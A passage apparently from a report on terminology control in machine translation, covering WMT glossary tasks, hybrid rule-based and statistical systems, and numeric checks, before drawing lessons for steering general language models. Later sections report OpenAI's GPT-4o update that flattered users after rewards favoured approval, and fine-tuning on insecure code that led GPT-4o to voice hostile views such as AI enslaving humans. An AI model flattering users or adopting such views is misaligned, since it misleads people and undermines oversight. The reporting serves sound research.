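| Version | Terminology accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 93.9% |
| Stricter instructions about terms | 97.5% |
| Stricter instructions and a longer final check | 99.4% |
| Standard prompts with older models | 98.4% |
| Standard prompts, with the terms for a whole batch of sentences in one list | 71.5% |

The last version scored 22.4 points lower than the first. Di Rosa thinks the models removed apparent duplicates and conflicts from the combined list, and then failed to apply some terms in sentences that needed them. The older models also followed the glossary better than the newer ones with the same standard prompts, so a company that replaces its model cannot assume that terminology will improve along with general quality.

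The system processes about four times as much text as a single model. According to Di Rosa, it also reduces the time people spend correcting terms by 40–60%, which saves more than the extra processing costs. Customers' glossaries often contain duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries, so the company uses a language model to filter them before use. ECMT's coders did similar work on a larger scale.

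### Long documents and long glossaries

The second part of the WMT 2025 task was closer to professional translation. Systems translated chapters from the annual reports of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority between English and traditional Chinese. Each chapter had up to 2,000 English words and came with the whole report's glossary, which could contain 1,000 entries, many of which did not occur in the chapter.

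Four teams took part. Their average accuracy with the right glossary was between 72.8% and 83.6%.

| System | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandA-WMT | 78.9% | 88.3% | 83.6% |
| MeGuMa | 96.6% | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Erlendur | 85.4% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| STITCH | 70.9% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano (baseline) | 51.6% | 57.9% | 54.7% |

The baseline fell from 90.7% on sentences to 54.7% on documents. But CommandA-WMT scored slightly higher on documents than its 79.9% on sentences, so length does not explain everything. The languages and subject also changed, and o3-term-guide did not enter the document part of the task.

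The method of scoring changed too. On sentences, the organisers only checked whether a prescribed translation appeared. On documents, they counted its occurrences. For each term, the score was

the smaller of 1 and (occurrences of the prescribed translations ÷ occurrences of the source term),

and the final result was the average over all terms. If a source term occurs ten times and the prescribed translation eight times, the score is 0.8. A translator who writes "it" or shortens a long name on second mention therefore loses points, even if the text reads better.

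### What string matching misses

All these accuracy figures come from string matching, in which a program looks for the prescribed words in the output. The WMT program also compares dictionary forms, so it can recognise many inflected terms. But it does not check whether a term is in the right place or has the right ending, and it counts every unlisted synonym as a failure.

Human translators often use such synonyms. In *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied research papers and conference talks about language technology, translated from English into French. In one sentence, the human translation uses both *parole rapportée* and *discours rapporté* for "reported speech". Both are correct, and French academic writers often vary their wording to avoid repetition.

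Dahan and colleagues compared the human translations with those of four open language models, prompted with and without a glossary, by the share of terms that matched the glossary.

| | Research papers | Conference talks |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 81.5% | 72.3% |
| Models without glossary | 77.8–79.9% | 69.9–74.1% |
| Models with glossary | 85.4–88.8% | 78.4–87.4% |

The models with a glossary scored higher than the human translators. This would help in a safety manual, where each part should always have the same name. In a research paper, it may only mean that the text is more repetitive.

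To measure what was lost, Dahan and colleagues checked whether the French translations preserved variation in the English. For instance, if an author shortens "automatic translation system" to "translation system", the French should be shorter too. With a glossary, all four models preserved less of this variation in the research papers. In the talks, two preserved less and two preserved more, although there were few cases to count. The human translations of the papers scored lowest on this measure, so a lower score does not necessarily mean a worse translation.

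*TermJudge* (2026) examined the same models' translations with a method meant to separate valid synonyms from errors. A program first accepts every term that matches the expected translation. Using the surrounding document, a language model then checks whether each remaining translation is wrong and, if not, whether there was a good reason to vary it. The model accepted *annotation humaine* ("human annotation") for "annotation" as a helpful clarification at first mention, but rejected *incorporation de mots* for "word embedding" because specialists write *plongement lexical*.

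| Judgement | Papers, no glossary | Papers, glossary | Talks, no glossary | Talks, glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the expected term | 72.2% | 78.5% | 67.5% | 79.2% |
| Justified variation | 11.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| Unjustified variation | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Wrong term | 11.7% | 8.4% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Other errors | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The glossary raised matches in the papers by 6.3 points. It also reduced justified variation by 2.4 points, so about 38% of the variation it removed had been acceptable. In the talks, the share was about 15%. The glossary therefore did more good than harm in both, but the loss of valid variation in the papers was not trivial.

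The language model's judgements are uncertain. On 3,373 terms that people had labelled, it agreed with them about whether there was an error 77.5% of the time, and it found 61% of the errors. It accepted 40 of 65 literal translations that specialists do not use, and described one of them as well established. String matching would avoid this mistake if the glossary contained the right term.

### Polish and Basque in 2026

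The WMT 2026 task kept long documents and added two languages with many word endings, Polish and Basque. Systems translated engineering and medical texts from English into Polish, and engineering texts from Spanish into Basque. Each glossary again covered a whole collection of documents. The organisers also planned to check whether the terms fit the grammar of their sentences.

Liao and Melero give the official terminology scores for the best eight of 22 entries. The average for both languages ranged from 93.4% to 95.7%, while the human translation scored 96.4%. Some of these results were:

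| Translation | Polish | Basque | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.6% | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| HW-TSC | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| TaT | 97.2% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| SalamandraTA | 93.2% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

These scores are far higher than those for the finance documents of 2025, but the languages, texts and scoring differ, so not all of the difference can be attributed to progress. The scores do show that the best systems can now use most of a glossary even in long documents.

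Five of the eight systems scored higher on terminology than the human translator in Polish, but they were probably not better at it in any useful sense. The glossary gave *klapa bagażnika* as the translation of both "boot lid" and "trunk lid". A system that follows it has to translate "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" as *zarówno klapa bagażnika, jak i klapa bagażnika*, which names the same thing twice. Any editor would change this, which would lower the terminology score.

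SalamandraTA's developers met this conflict in their own system. It splits a document into passages of about 500 words and gives the model only the glossary entries that occur in each passage. It then corrects weak sentences and uses an automatic quality score to decide whether each correction helped. The score tended to favour corrections that removed repeated terms, so the developers added a rule that rejects a correction if it lowers terminology accuracy in the document.

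The rule keeps glossary terms in the translation even when the result is clumsy. The program can also miss an entry before translation starts. If it does not recognise an inflected word as a glossary term, it does not pass the entry to the model. A translator who finds a term missing then has to work out whether the model failed to apply the entry or never received it.

A second part of the 2026 task supplied sample translations instead of a glossary. Systems had to work out the terms from these samples and use the same terms and style in new documents. The announced measures covered general quality, grammar and terminology, but included no separate score for style.

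### Correcting Turkish terms

A separate task for English and Turkish tested whether models would use an expert's preferred term instead of a familiar one. Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, collected 3,300 sentence pairs from Wikipedia articles and thesis abstracts in mathematics, physics and computer science. Trained annotators linked the terms to terimler.org, a Turkish terminology website, and corrected translations that differed from it.

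In one part of the task, the system received a sentence, the terms to correct and an expert's hint. It had to write the preferred term with the right Turkish endings. For instance, the hint might be *motor* when the sentence needed *motorlarda*, "in engines". The organisers kept only terms that needed correction, so a model could not score well by repeating its usual choice.

The models tended to return to familiar terms despite the hints. The organisers' summary, GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), places them well behind human experts at following expert terminology. The general models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The scoring was also strict. Answers had to match exactly, and even the annotators matched the expected correction only 68% of the time in quality checks.

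In another part, where systems corrected whole sentences and had to find the terms themselves, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2. But the score measured how closely the whole sentence resembled the reference, and the prompt for GPT-5.2 apparently asked for standard scientific terms without supplying the glossary. The result shows that training on the right kind of text can help a small model, but not that the small model follows instructions better.

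The annotators also found problems in the terminology website. After the organisers removed duplicates, 294 comments remained. Most suggested synonyms, but 37 reported typing errors, 22 possible errors of meaning and 21 definite errors. A system that followed every entry would have copied these mistakes into its translations.

### Glossaries and styles at the Commission today

The Commission's current service, eTranslation, lets users upload a glossary and choose a translation style. Users can now do for themselves what they had to ask ECMT's coders to do in 2001, when an official with a list of preferred terms had to wait for somebody to add it to a private dictionary.

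The upload does not replace the coders' judgement about when a term applies. A user who uploads IATE entries unchanged could repeat the Hungarian error, because the list would still omit the main meaning of "commission". A shorter glossary made for one document is safer, since each word is more likely to have only one meaning there. The user can also remove entries for words the system already translates correctly.

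Users can check part of the result with a simple program that lists every glossary term whose prescribed translation is missing. It will raise false alarms when a translator would have used a pronoun or a synonym, but a person can review these quickly. The program will not catch *jutalék* in a sentence about the European Commission, because there the prescribed term is present but wrong.

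## Did combining rules with statistics preserve control?

Combining rules with statistics preserved control only when the rules ran last. If a statistical system or a neural network produced the final text, it could undo the effect of any earlier rule. SYSTRAN's developers tried both orders. Running statistics last raised BLEU more than running the rules last did, but it changed nearly every sentence and often damaged the meaning. With the rules last, every entry could still be corrected. Rules are now used mainly in translation for small languages and in programs that check a neural system's numbers, names and formatting.

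### Which component runs last

Rule-based systems were weaker at word choice, and statistical systems were weaker at grammar. Thurmair (2009), in *Comparing different architectures of hybrid Machine Translation systems*, sorted hybrids of the two into three groups.

- Coupling leaves complete systems as they are. In series, one system corrects another's output. In parallel, several systems translate the same sentence, and a program picks the best version or assembles a new one from pieces.
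- An extended system is mainly of one kind, with some material from the other.
- A genuine hybrid is a new design built from parts of both. The METIS projects, for example, analysed the source with grammatical tools, looked up the words in a bilingual dictionary and composed the sentence with a statistical language model.

| Design | What runs last | What developers can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, then a statistical corrector | Statistics | Nothing that the rules decided |
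| Parallel systems, whole sentences selected | Statistics | Each sentence is one system's intact output |
| Rule-based system with learned dictionary entries | Rules | An entry applies unless another rule overrides it |
| Statistical system with phrases from a rule-based one | Statistics | The phrase is available, but the search may not choose it |
| METIS | Statistics | Words come from the dictionary, but their order may be wrong |

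Thurmair reports that parallel systems seemed to gain 2 to 3 BLEU points, although at a 2009 workshop they did not clearly beat the best single system. They also needed too much computing power for most practical uses. Adding phrases from a rule-based system to a phrase table helped with unfamiliar subjects, but the output could be less grammatical than the rule-based system's own because the statistical search ran last. METIS performed about as well as a basic statistical system and worse than SYSTRAN in every language pair, though its developers had put in far less work.

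### A statistical corrector for SYSTRAN

The statistical layer that failed SYSTRAN's eight-to-one standard in 2007 was coupled in series with the rule-based system. For German into English, Dugast and colleagues had SYSTRAN translate German texts that already had human translations. They then trained Moses to turn SYSTRAN's English into the human translations. In use, the layer received only SYSTRAN's output, not the German. Canada's National Research Council ran the same kind of experiment between English and French with its own statistical system.

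The BLEU score for German into English rose by about 10 points on parliamentary text. Some of that gain probably came from matching the wording of the references, but many changes were real improvements. For instance, "a unique currency in all the continent" became "a single currency for the whole continent" in a translation from Spanish.

The layer changed 95–100% of sentences, depending on the language pair, while a typical update to the US Air Force's SYSTRAN changed 1–3%. Dugast and colleagues could only sample the layer's effects, classifying the changes in 100 sentences translated from English into French.

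| Type of change | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Different word, same meaning | 59 | 7 |
| Fixed expression | 15 | 1 |
| Word with a different meaning or part of speech | 15 | 24 |
| Article or other determiner | 20 | 3 |
| Preposition | 12 | 9 |
| Tense | 2 | 8 |
| Gender | 2 | 8 |
| Other | 20 | 19 |
| All | 145 | 79 |

Another 43 changes made the text neither better nor worse. Overall, there were about 1.8 improvements for each degradation, far below eight to one. The first two rows alone would have met that ratio, with 74 improvements and 8 degradations. Replacing *politiciens* with the more usual *hommes politiques* is a typical example.

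The statistical layer had no way to limit itself to safe kinds of change. SYSTRAN translated "Despite occasional grumbles" as *En dépit des grognements occasionnels*, which is understandable. The layer changed this to *En dépit des maux économiser*, roughly "despite the ills to save". Because nothing in the layer controlled French word endings, it also introduced errors of tense, gender and number, which made up a quarter of the degradations.

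The layer also made errors harder to correct. SYSTRAN's policy was that developers should be able to explain any translation and change the rule behind it. But a coder could correct a dictionary entry and still get the wrong word, because the layer might replace the corrected word.

Dugast and colleagues proposed either constraining the statistical layer with grammar or using separate statistical tools for narrow tasks, such as choosing articles. Thurmair describes a later system that kept the rule-based sentence structure and used statistics only to try local alternatives. This improved word choice but helped less with sentences the rules had analysed wrongly.

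### Learned entries in a rule-based system

Dugast, Senellart and Koehn (2009), in *Selective addition of corpus-extracted phrasal lexical rules*, reversed the order for English into French. They used statistics to write dictionary entries and left the translation to SYSTRAN's rules. The method has five steps:

1. A program aligns the words of parliamentary texts and collects phrase pairs, as it would for a phrase-based system.
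2. SYSTRAN's dictionary tool works out the grammar of each pair. It keeps a pair only if both sides are the same kind of phrase, such as two noun phrases. With one translation for each English phrase, this leaves about a million entries.
3. SYSTRAN translates the training sentences to which an entry applies, once with the entry and once without it, and a program compares the BLEU scores.
4. The program discards the entry if it improves only one sentence, or if it improves fewer than 1.3 sentences for each one it makes worse.
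5. The program adds the surviving entries to the dictionary and tests longer ones, up to six words.

About 67,000 entries survived. People then compared the new translations with those of the original system.

| Dictionary | BLEU | Better | Worse | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.2 | – | – | – |
| With all learned entries | 21.4 | 20% | 69% | 12% |
| With tested entries only | 27.1 | 64% | 22% | 14% |

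Untested entries did more harm than good. Wrong or unsuitable translations caused only a quarter of the deteriorations, while grammatical ambiguity caused 40% and clashes with other rules caused 28%. "Sound progress", for example, is a reasonable entry by itself, but a program that treats it as a fixed unit can misread "rapid and sound progress", where both adjectives describe the noun. As with the "bowl of flight", nobody could have found the problem by checking the entry alone.

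The gain of 2.9 BLEU points is much smaller than the 10 points from the statistical layer, but the language pairs differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of the translation quality given up to keep control. The tested entries improved about 2.9 sentences for each one they made worse, also below eight to one. But a coder can correct the remaining errors, because each learned entry is an ordinary dictionary entry that the coder can find, narrow or delete.

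### Rules for small languages

Apertium is an open-source platform for rule-based translation that developers use mainly for closely related languages. The Polish-to-Silesian translator mentioned earlier runs on it. *Precision over Scale* compares this translator with neural systems on three sets of sentences, and the table gives the BLEU scores. TranslateGemma is a small open model from Google, which the Polish team trained further on 22,783 sentence pairs.

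| Test | Rule-based | GPT-5.4 | Google Translate | TranslateGemma, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLTT (literary) | 10.3 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| BOUQuET | 36.7 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 26.3 |
| FLORES (formal) | 14.9 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 12.9 |

The rule-based system scored highest on two of the three tests. Its developers compiled the literary test, but they did not compile BOUQuET, where its lead was largest. Google may have trained its system on the FLORES sentences, which have been public for years. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so the rule-based system's lead may now be smaller.

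The rule-based system's errors were also easier to anticipate. Most came from homographs, such as the Polish *martwi*, which can mean "worries" or "the dead". The program translated it as "the dead" in a sentence that meant "Your father worries too much". A Polish speaker could learn to check such words. Google Translate's errors were less predictable. In a sentence inviting readers to contact "us" by phone, it wrote "them" and used a verb that means "understand". More rules could fix the homograph errors, but nobody has estimated how many homographs remain or how long the work would take.

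Apertium also supplies training data for neural systems. Few human translations exist between Spanish and Aragonese, a language of northern Spain, so developers translate Spanish texts with Apertium and train networks on the output. *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (De la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues, 2026) compares two such networks, TAN-IBE and IbRo-nllb, with the paper's own model, which learned to write Aragonese from text written by people, mostly on Wikipedia.

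| Spanish into Aragonese (BLEU) | TAN-IBE | IbRo-nllb | Model trained on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 60.4 | 59.9 | 44.0 |
| Wikipedia | 45.0 | 42.6 | 50.9 |

The ranking reverses because Aragonese has more than one written form. The FLORES+ reference mostly uses *lo* for "the", as do the networks trained on Apertium's output, while Wikipedia mostly uses *o*. The Wikipedia test favours the third model, which was trained on Wikipedia text. So neither test shows which system is better.

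The two networks had kept the spelling and grammar that Apertium's developers chose, but developers could no longer edit those choices directly. An editor who prefers *o* can change Apertium's dictionary and rules, whereas making the same change in the networks would require developers to prepare new training text and train them again. SalamandraTA-7B, a larger language model, scored 59.1 on FLORES+ in this direction and was the best system in most other directions, so Apertium's role in translating these languages may be shrinking.

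A language model can also consult rule-based resources while it translates. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested this on literary sentences in Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt, four minority languages of Russia. All four have hand-built dictionaries and programs that analyse word forms. A linguist judged whether Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, conveyed the meaning of 272 sentences in its English translations.

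| Help given to the model | Accepted | Replaced by something unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 183 |
| Analyses and dictionary entries in the prompt | 43 | 96 |
| Tools that the model can call | 55 | 83 |

Whether the analyses helped depended on the dictionary. The Udmurt dictionary has no English side, and adding Udmurt analyses to the prompt did not increase accepted translations. Without the analyses, the model translated the Moksha for "His chin trembled" as "The sun is setting". With them, it wrote "She is trembling", which is still wrong but much closer.

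The model could still ignore the resources, and about 80% of its translations failed even with the tools. It translated the Komi for "Dear, precious mother!" as "Donna, dear mother!" because it treated *dona*, "dear", as a name. Other models often could not use the tools. Of 31 models, 14 never called one, and half of the calls from the rest specified a language the tools did not support.

### Fixed checks around a network

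A program that runs after a neural system can enforce a rule if it is allowed to reject or repair the output. Unlike constrained decoding, the program needs no access to the network.

One common method keeps sensitive text out of the network. *SEATauBench* (2026) describes software that replaces booking numbers and status codes with placeholders before translation, then restores the originals. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) reports on a similar process for personal details such as names. Each translation was checked automatically, and if it failed, a second model tried again under the same checks. Only 164 of about 69,000 inputs, or 0.24%, were still rejected. METEO rejected about 20% of the words it received, but it tested whether it could analyse the whole sentence. The newer checks test much less, mainly whether the markers survived, and include an automatic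 estimate of quality.

A fluent translation can fail such a check. *From Tool Use to Technological Agency* (2026) gives an invented example from software, "Delete {count} files?", where the program replaces {count} with a number. The Catalan candidate *Vols eliminar els fitxers seleccionats?* ("Do you want to delete the selected files?") reads well but omits {count}, so a simple comparison flags it. The same comparison would not catch a translation that kept {count} but said "save" instead of "delete".

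Formatting tags, such as those that mark bold text, are harder to protect because they have to surround the right words. *CzechDocs* (2026) describes two methods. In the first, software removes the tags before translation and reinserts them afterward by estimating which translated words correspond to the tagged ones. Software then controls which tags return, but it may put them around the wrong words. In the second, the network translates the text with the tags in it. The network may lose a tag, but a program can detect this by counting them.

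Fixed checks can also find errors that general quality scores barely reflect. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a model that sometimes wrote Hindi digits in computer code and web addresses, where only ordinary digits work. Removing one instruction from the prompt cut these errors from 1,012 to 607, while the average quality score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1. A rule banning Hindi digits everywhere would have caught the rest but also rejected acceptable prose.

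Repairing numbers automatically is riskier than flagging them. Chinese counts large amounts in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so 1,000 of the larger unit is 100 billion. Llama 3.1 8B translated this amount as "$10 billion". In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model list each number in the source with its counterpart in the translation. Ordinary software then converted both to digits and corrected the translation where they differed. For large units translated from English into Chinese, this repair raised Llama's accuracy from 74% to 96%, while explaining the conversion in the prompt raised it only to 77%.

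Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tried the same approach on dates, times and numbers between English and German, where the format also had to be adapted (for example, "5:30 PM" becomes "17:30 Uhr"). Averaged over five small models, the approach cut accuracy from 50% to 27%, while rules in the prompt raised it to 53%. Two of the models often copied the example in their instructions instead of listing the values in the sentence, but the other three also lost 21 to 26 percentage points.

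Each value earned one point for the right quantity and one for the right format. The best model's score on numbers fell from about 90% to 50%, which would happen if the repair usually kept one point and lost the other. In both experiments, fixed software made the final change but relied on a language model to find the values. A program that sent mismatches to a translator would have raised false alarms in such cases but would not have overwritten correct numbers.

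## What does the record imply for steering general models?

Steering a general language model means changing the trained model's behavior through instructions, further training, changes to its internal activity or limits on its output. Developers have tried all of these on translation systems, and what they learned applies best to general models where the mechanism is the same, as with instructions and further training. The translation record is less useful for checking results, because much of what general models do has no source text to compare it with. Few studies have examined translation systems and general models side by side, so most comparisons are inferences from separate findings.

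### Following many instructions

The best translation systems use about 99% of the terms in a short glossary. General models are given similar instructions, such as "Write more than 400 words", which a program can check just as easily. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews tests of how compliance changes as the number of such instructions grows.

In one of these tests, IFScale (2025), 20 models had to write a business report that included every word from a list of 10 to 500. When the list had 500 words, even the best models included only 68% of them. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless until the list reached a certain length and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. Newer models can probably handle longer lists.

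An operator with a list of rules usually needs the model to follow all of them. If a model follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, then

P(no violation) = pⁿ.

If a model follows each rule 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all the rules in 90% of its answers when there are 10 rules, but in only 45% when there are 80. If it follows each rule 95% of the time, the figures are 60% and 2%. Real failures are not fully independent, but the measured results follow the same pattern. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Kutomanov, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules and varied the format of the list and its place in the prompt. By 80 rules, almost every answer from every model broke at least one rule, however the list was presented.

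Kutomanov's own experiment resembled applying a glossary to meaningless text. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. The model got 95% of the replacements right with up to 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 rules when every word in the text had to be replaced. A find-and-replace program would make no mistakes even with a million rules. But if an entry wrongly translated "Commission" as a fee, the program would repeat that error every time, while a language model might avoid it.

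More realistic tests mix different kinds of instruction. AdvancedIF (2025) has 1,645 conversations written by experts, each with up to 20 criteria. GPT-5 met all the criteria in 77.9% of the conversations, the best result Kutomanov lists. AgentIF (2025) takes its instructions from real agent applications. Some are conditional ("if …, then …"), and the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. SYSTRAN's coders used such conditions to keep "bowl" out of sentences about aircraft, but they didn't always succeed.

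AdvancedIF uses another language model as the judge, and such judges can give scores that are too high. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once and used a program to check each one. According to Kutomanov, with ten instructions the program gave a score of 0.213, while a judge model gave 0.657.

Users can foresee some of these failures. Compliance falls as instructions accumulate, and most errors on long lists are omissions. In IFScale, models given 150 to 200 instructions followed the later ones less often than the earlier ones. Compliance also falls as a conversation gets longer. In one test Kutomanov describes, accuracy over 50 turns fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In another test, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

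It is much harder to predict which instruction a model will fail to follow in a particular answer. Kutomanov describes a test that worded each task in several slightly different ways and gave credit only if the model succeeded with all of them. GPT-5 scored 18.3% lower than on the ordinary test, and the worst model scored 61.8% lower. Similarly, adding one word to a sentence could make a neural translation system hallucinate.

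### Formats that software enforces

Software can guarantee an output's format by restricting the word pieces the model may choose, as constrained decoding does with terms. At each step it sets the probability of every forbidden piece to zero and divides the rest among the permitted pieces:

p′(i) = p(i) ÷ (total probability of the permitted pieces).

Suppose a model has to classify the severity of a software fault from a report, and the output format permits only "low", "medium" and "high". The report doesn't contain enough information, so the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.70, "low" 0.15, "medium" 0.10 and "high" 0.05. The software that enforces the format removes "unknown", and the probability of "low" rises to 0.15 ÷ 0.30, or 0.50. The output passes every format check, but it gives a severity that the report doesn't support.

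The format has forced an answer where a refusal was justified. Designers can allow refusals like METEO's by including "unknown" among the permitted values, and a program can then send those cases to a person. This does not help when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and how the company reversed it.

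OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, the developers' software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals. In simplified form,

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each *r* measures something such as correctness or safety and each *w* is its weight. Phrase-based translation systems also added up weighted scores, though they did so each time they chose a translation, whereas these rewards change the model itself.

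The April update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which risked favoring flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and approval 0.5, the honest answer wins 1.10 to 1.05. If approval has a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer wins 1.23 to 1.18.

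In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may together have weakened the signal that limited flattery. SYSTRAN's developers had met a smaller version of this problem when two reasonable dictionary entries together produced the "bowl of flight".

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. The European Commission had likewise asked translators which of two statistical engines they preferred, without asking for details of the errors. A new version with a serious fault can pass this kind of preference test, especially if people enjoy the fault.

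This is also a problem for SYSTRAN's eight-to-one standard, which relies on reviewers to tell improvements from degradations. A user who likes a flattering answer would count it as an improvement, so a general model could meet the standard while getting worse. OpenAI does not make this comparison with SYSTRAN.

OpenAI acted quickly. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A dictionary correction in the Commission's rule-based system could also take effect within a day, but a coder there could withdraw one entry and keep the rest, whereas OpenAI withdrew the whole update, including anything good in it.

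### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can have effects far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

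In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users requested it for a computer security class. The resulting model did not become hostile, so the code alone cannot explain the change. The first model may have learned something more general from its examples, roughly how a malicious assistant behaves.

A translator who adds a bad sentence pair to a training archive expects bad translations of similar sentences. The translation studies described earlier found wider damage, but it was mostly a loss of ability. For example, training a model to translate Spanish lowered its scores on general tests. Betley and colleagues found a change in behaviour that a programming test would not have revealed. A developer who fine-tunes a general model should therefore retest behaviour that seems unrelated to the new examples. The Air Force's comparison of random sentences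 is a better precedent for this than a test set limited to the feature the developers had changed.

The misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning may be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it was broad but uneven across questions. They could predict how well aligned a model's answers to a question would be after the training from the internal activity that the question produced beforehand. The changes in activity on the training examples also overlapped moderately to highly with those on the test questions. If such predictions also work for other kinds of fine-tuning, developers could use them to choose which questions to retest first.

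Preventing the damage was harder. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one of the narrow tasks and found no strong version that learned it equally well while staying better aligned in general.

### Removing a subject from the training data

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit what its model Kimi K3.1 Pro could do by limiting what it learned. The company planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run and modify the model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training texts and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills.

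Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for this and other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

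The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also kept the released model's score below that of DeepSeek's model, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what open models can do in this field. But the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than its predecessor, about five sixths of the 57.2-point gain it would have made without the removal.

There are two likely reasons. According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more post-training, so the removal presumably didn't affect what K3 had already learned about hacking. Finding a flaw in a program also takes much the same skill as repairing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep the ability to repair flaws. The published scores do not distinguish between these two reasons.

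Canada's mistranslated hurricane statements had already shown that narrow training data does not make a system refuse unfamiliar tasks, so someone has to build or train it to refuse. Removing data is still useful when users can modify the model, because they may be able to train away a refusal faster than they can teach a missing skill.

### A code that prefers failure

Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules. METEO's designers had made the same choice for their translation system.

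Syzov (2026) explains in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft orders its AI models not to hack systems or deceive people* that Microsoft's code for its models takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task. The code sets absolute limits on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it also bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

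METEO could always detect that its analysis of a sentence had failed. A general model has to recognise that its next action would break a rule and then stop, and it can get either step wrong. It also has to tell the user that it has failed, or the user may assume the work is complete.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft has not yet used it in training, so there are no results on how well a model follows it. The tests with long lists of instructions give some reason for caution, although a model may follow rules learned in training more reliably than rules in a prompt.

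### Steering a model's internal activity

Researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity, to imitate the styles of literary translators. The method links auditing with correction, because researchers who find the part of the activity that represents a property may then be able to strengthen or weaken it.

One way to look for such parts is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates the activity of a layer, *h*, as a sum:

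h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each *d* is a feature, a fixed pattern of activity, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current text. The constant *b* is the same for every text. Most of the strengths are zero, so only a few features describe the activity at any one moment. People or language models label a feature by looking at texts in which it is strong. Researchers call the collection of features a dictionary, and it could work much like SYSTRAN's, with entries that an engineer can look up, read and change.

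*AxBench* (2025) tested whether this works better than simpler ways of steering. Its models, two small ones from Google, had to answer ordinary requests while bringing in a given concept. For the training examples, a language model wrote answers related to a concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A judge model then gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean,

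score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency),

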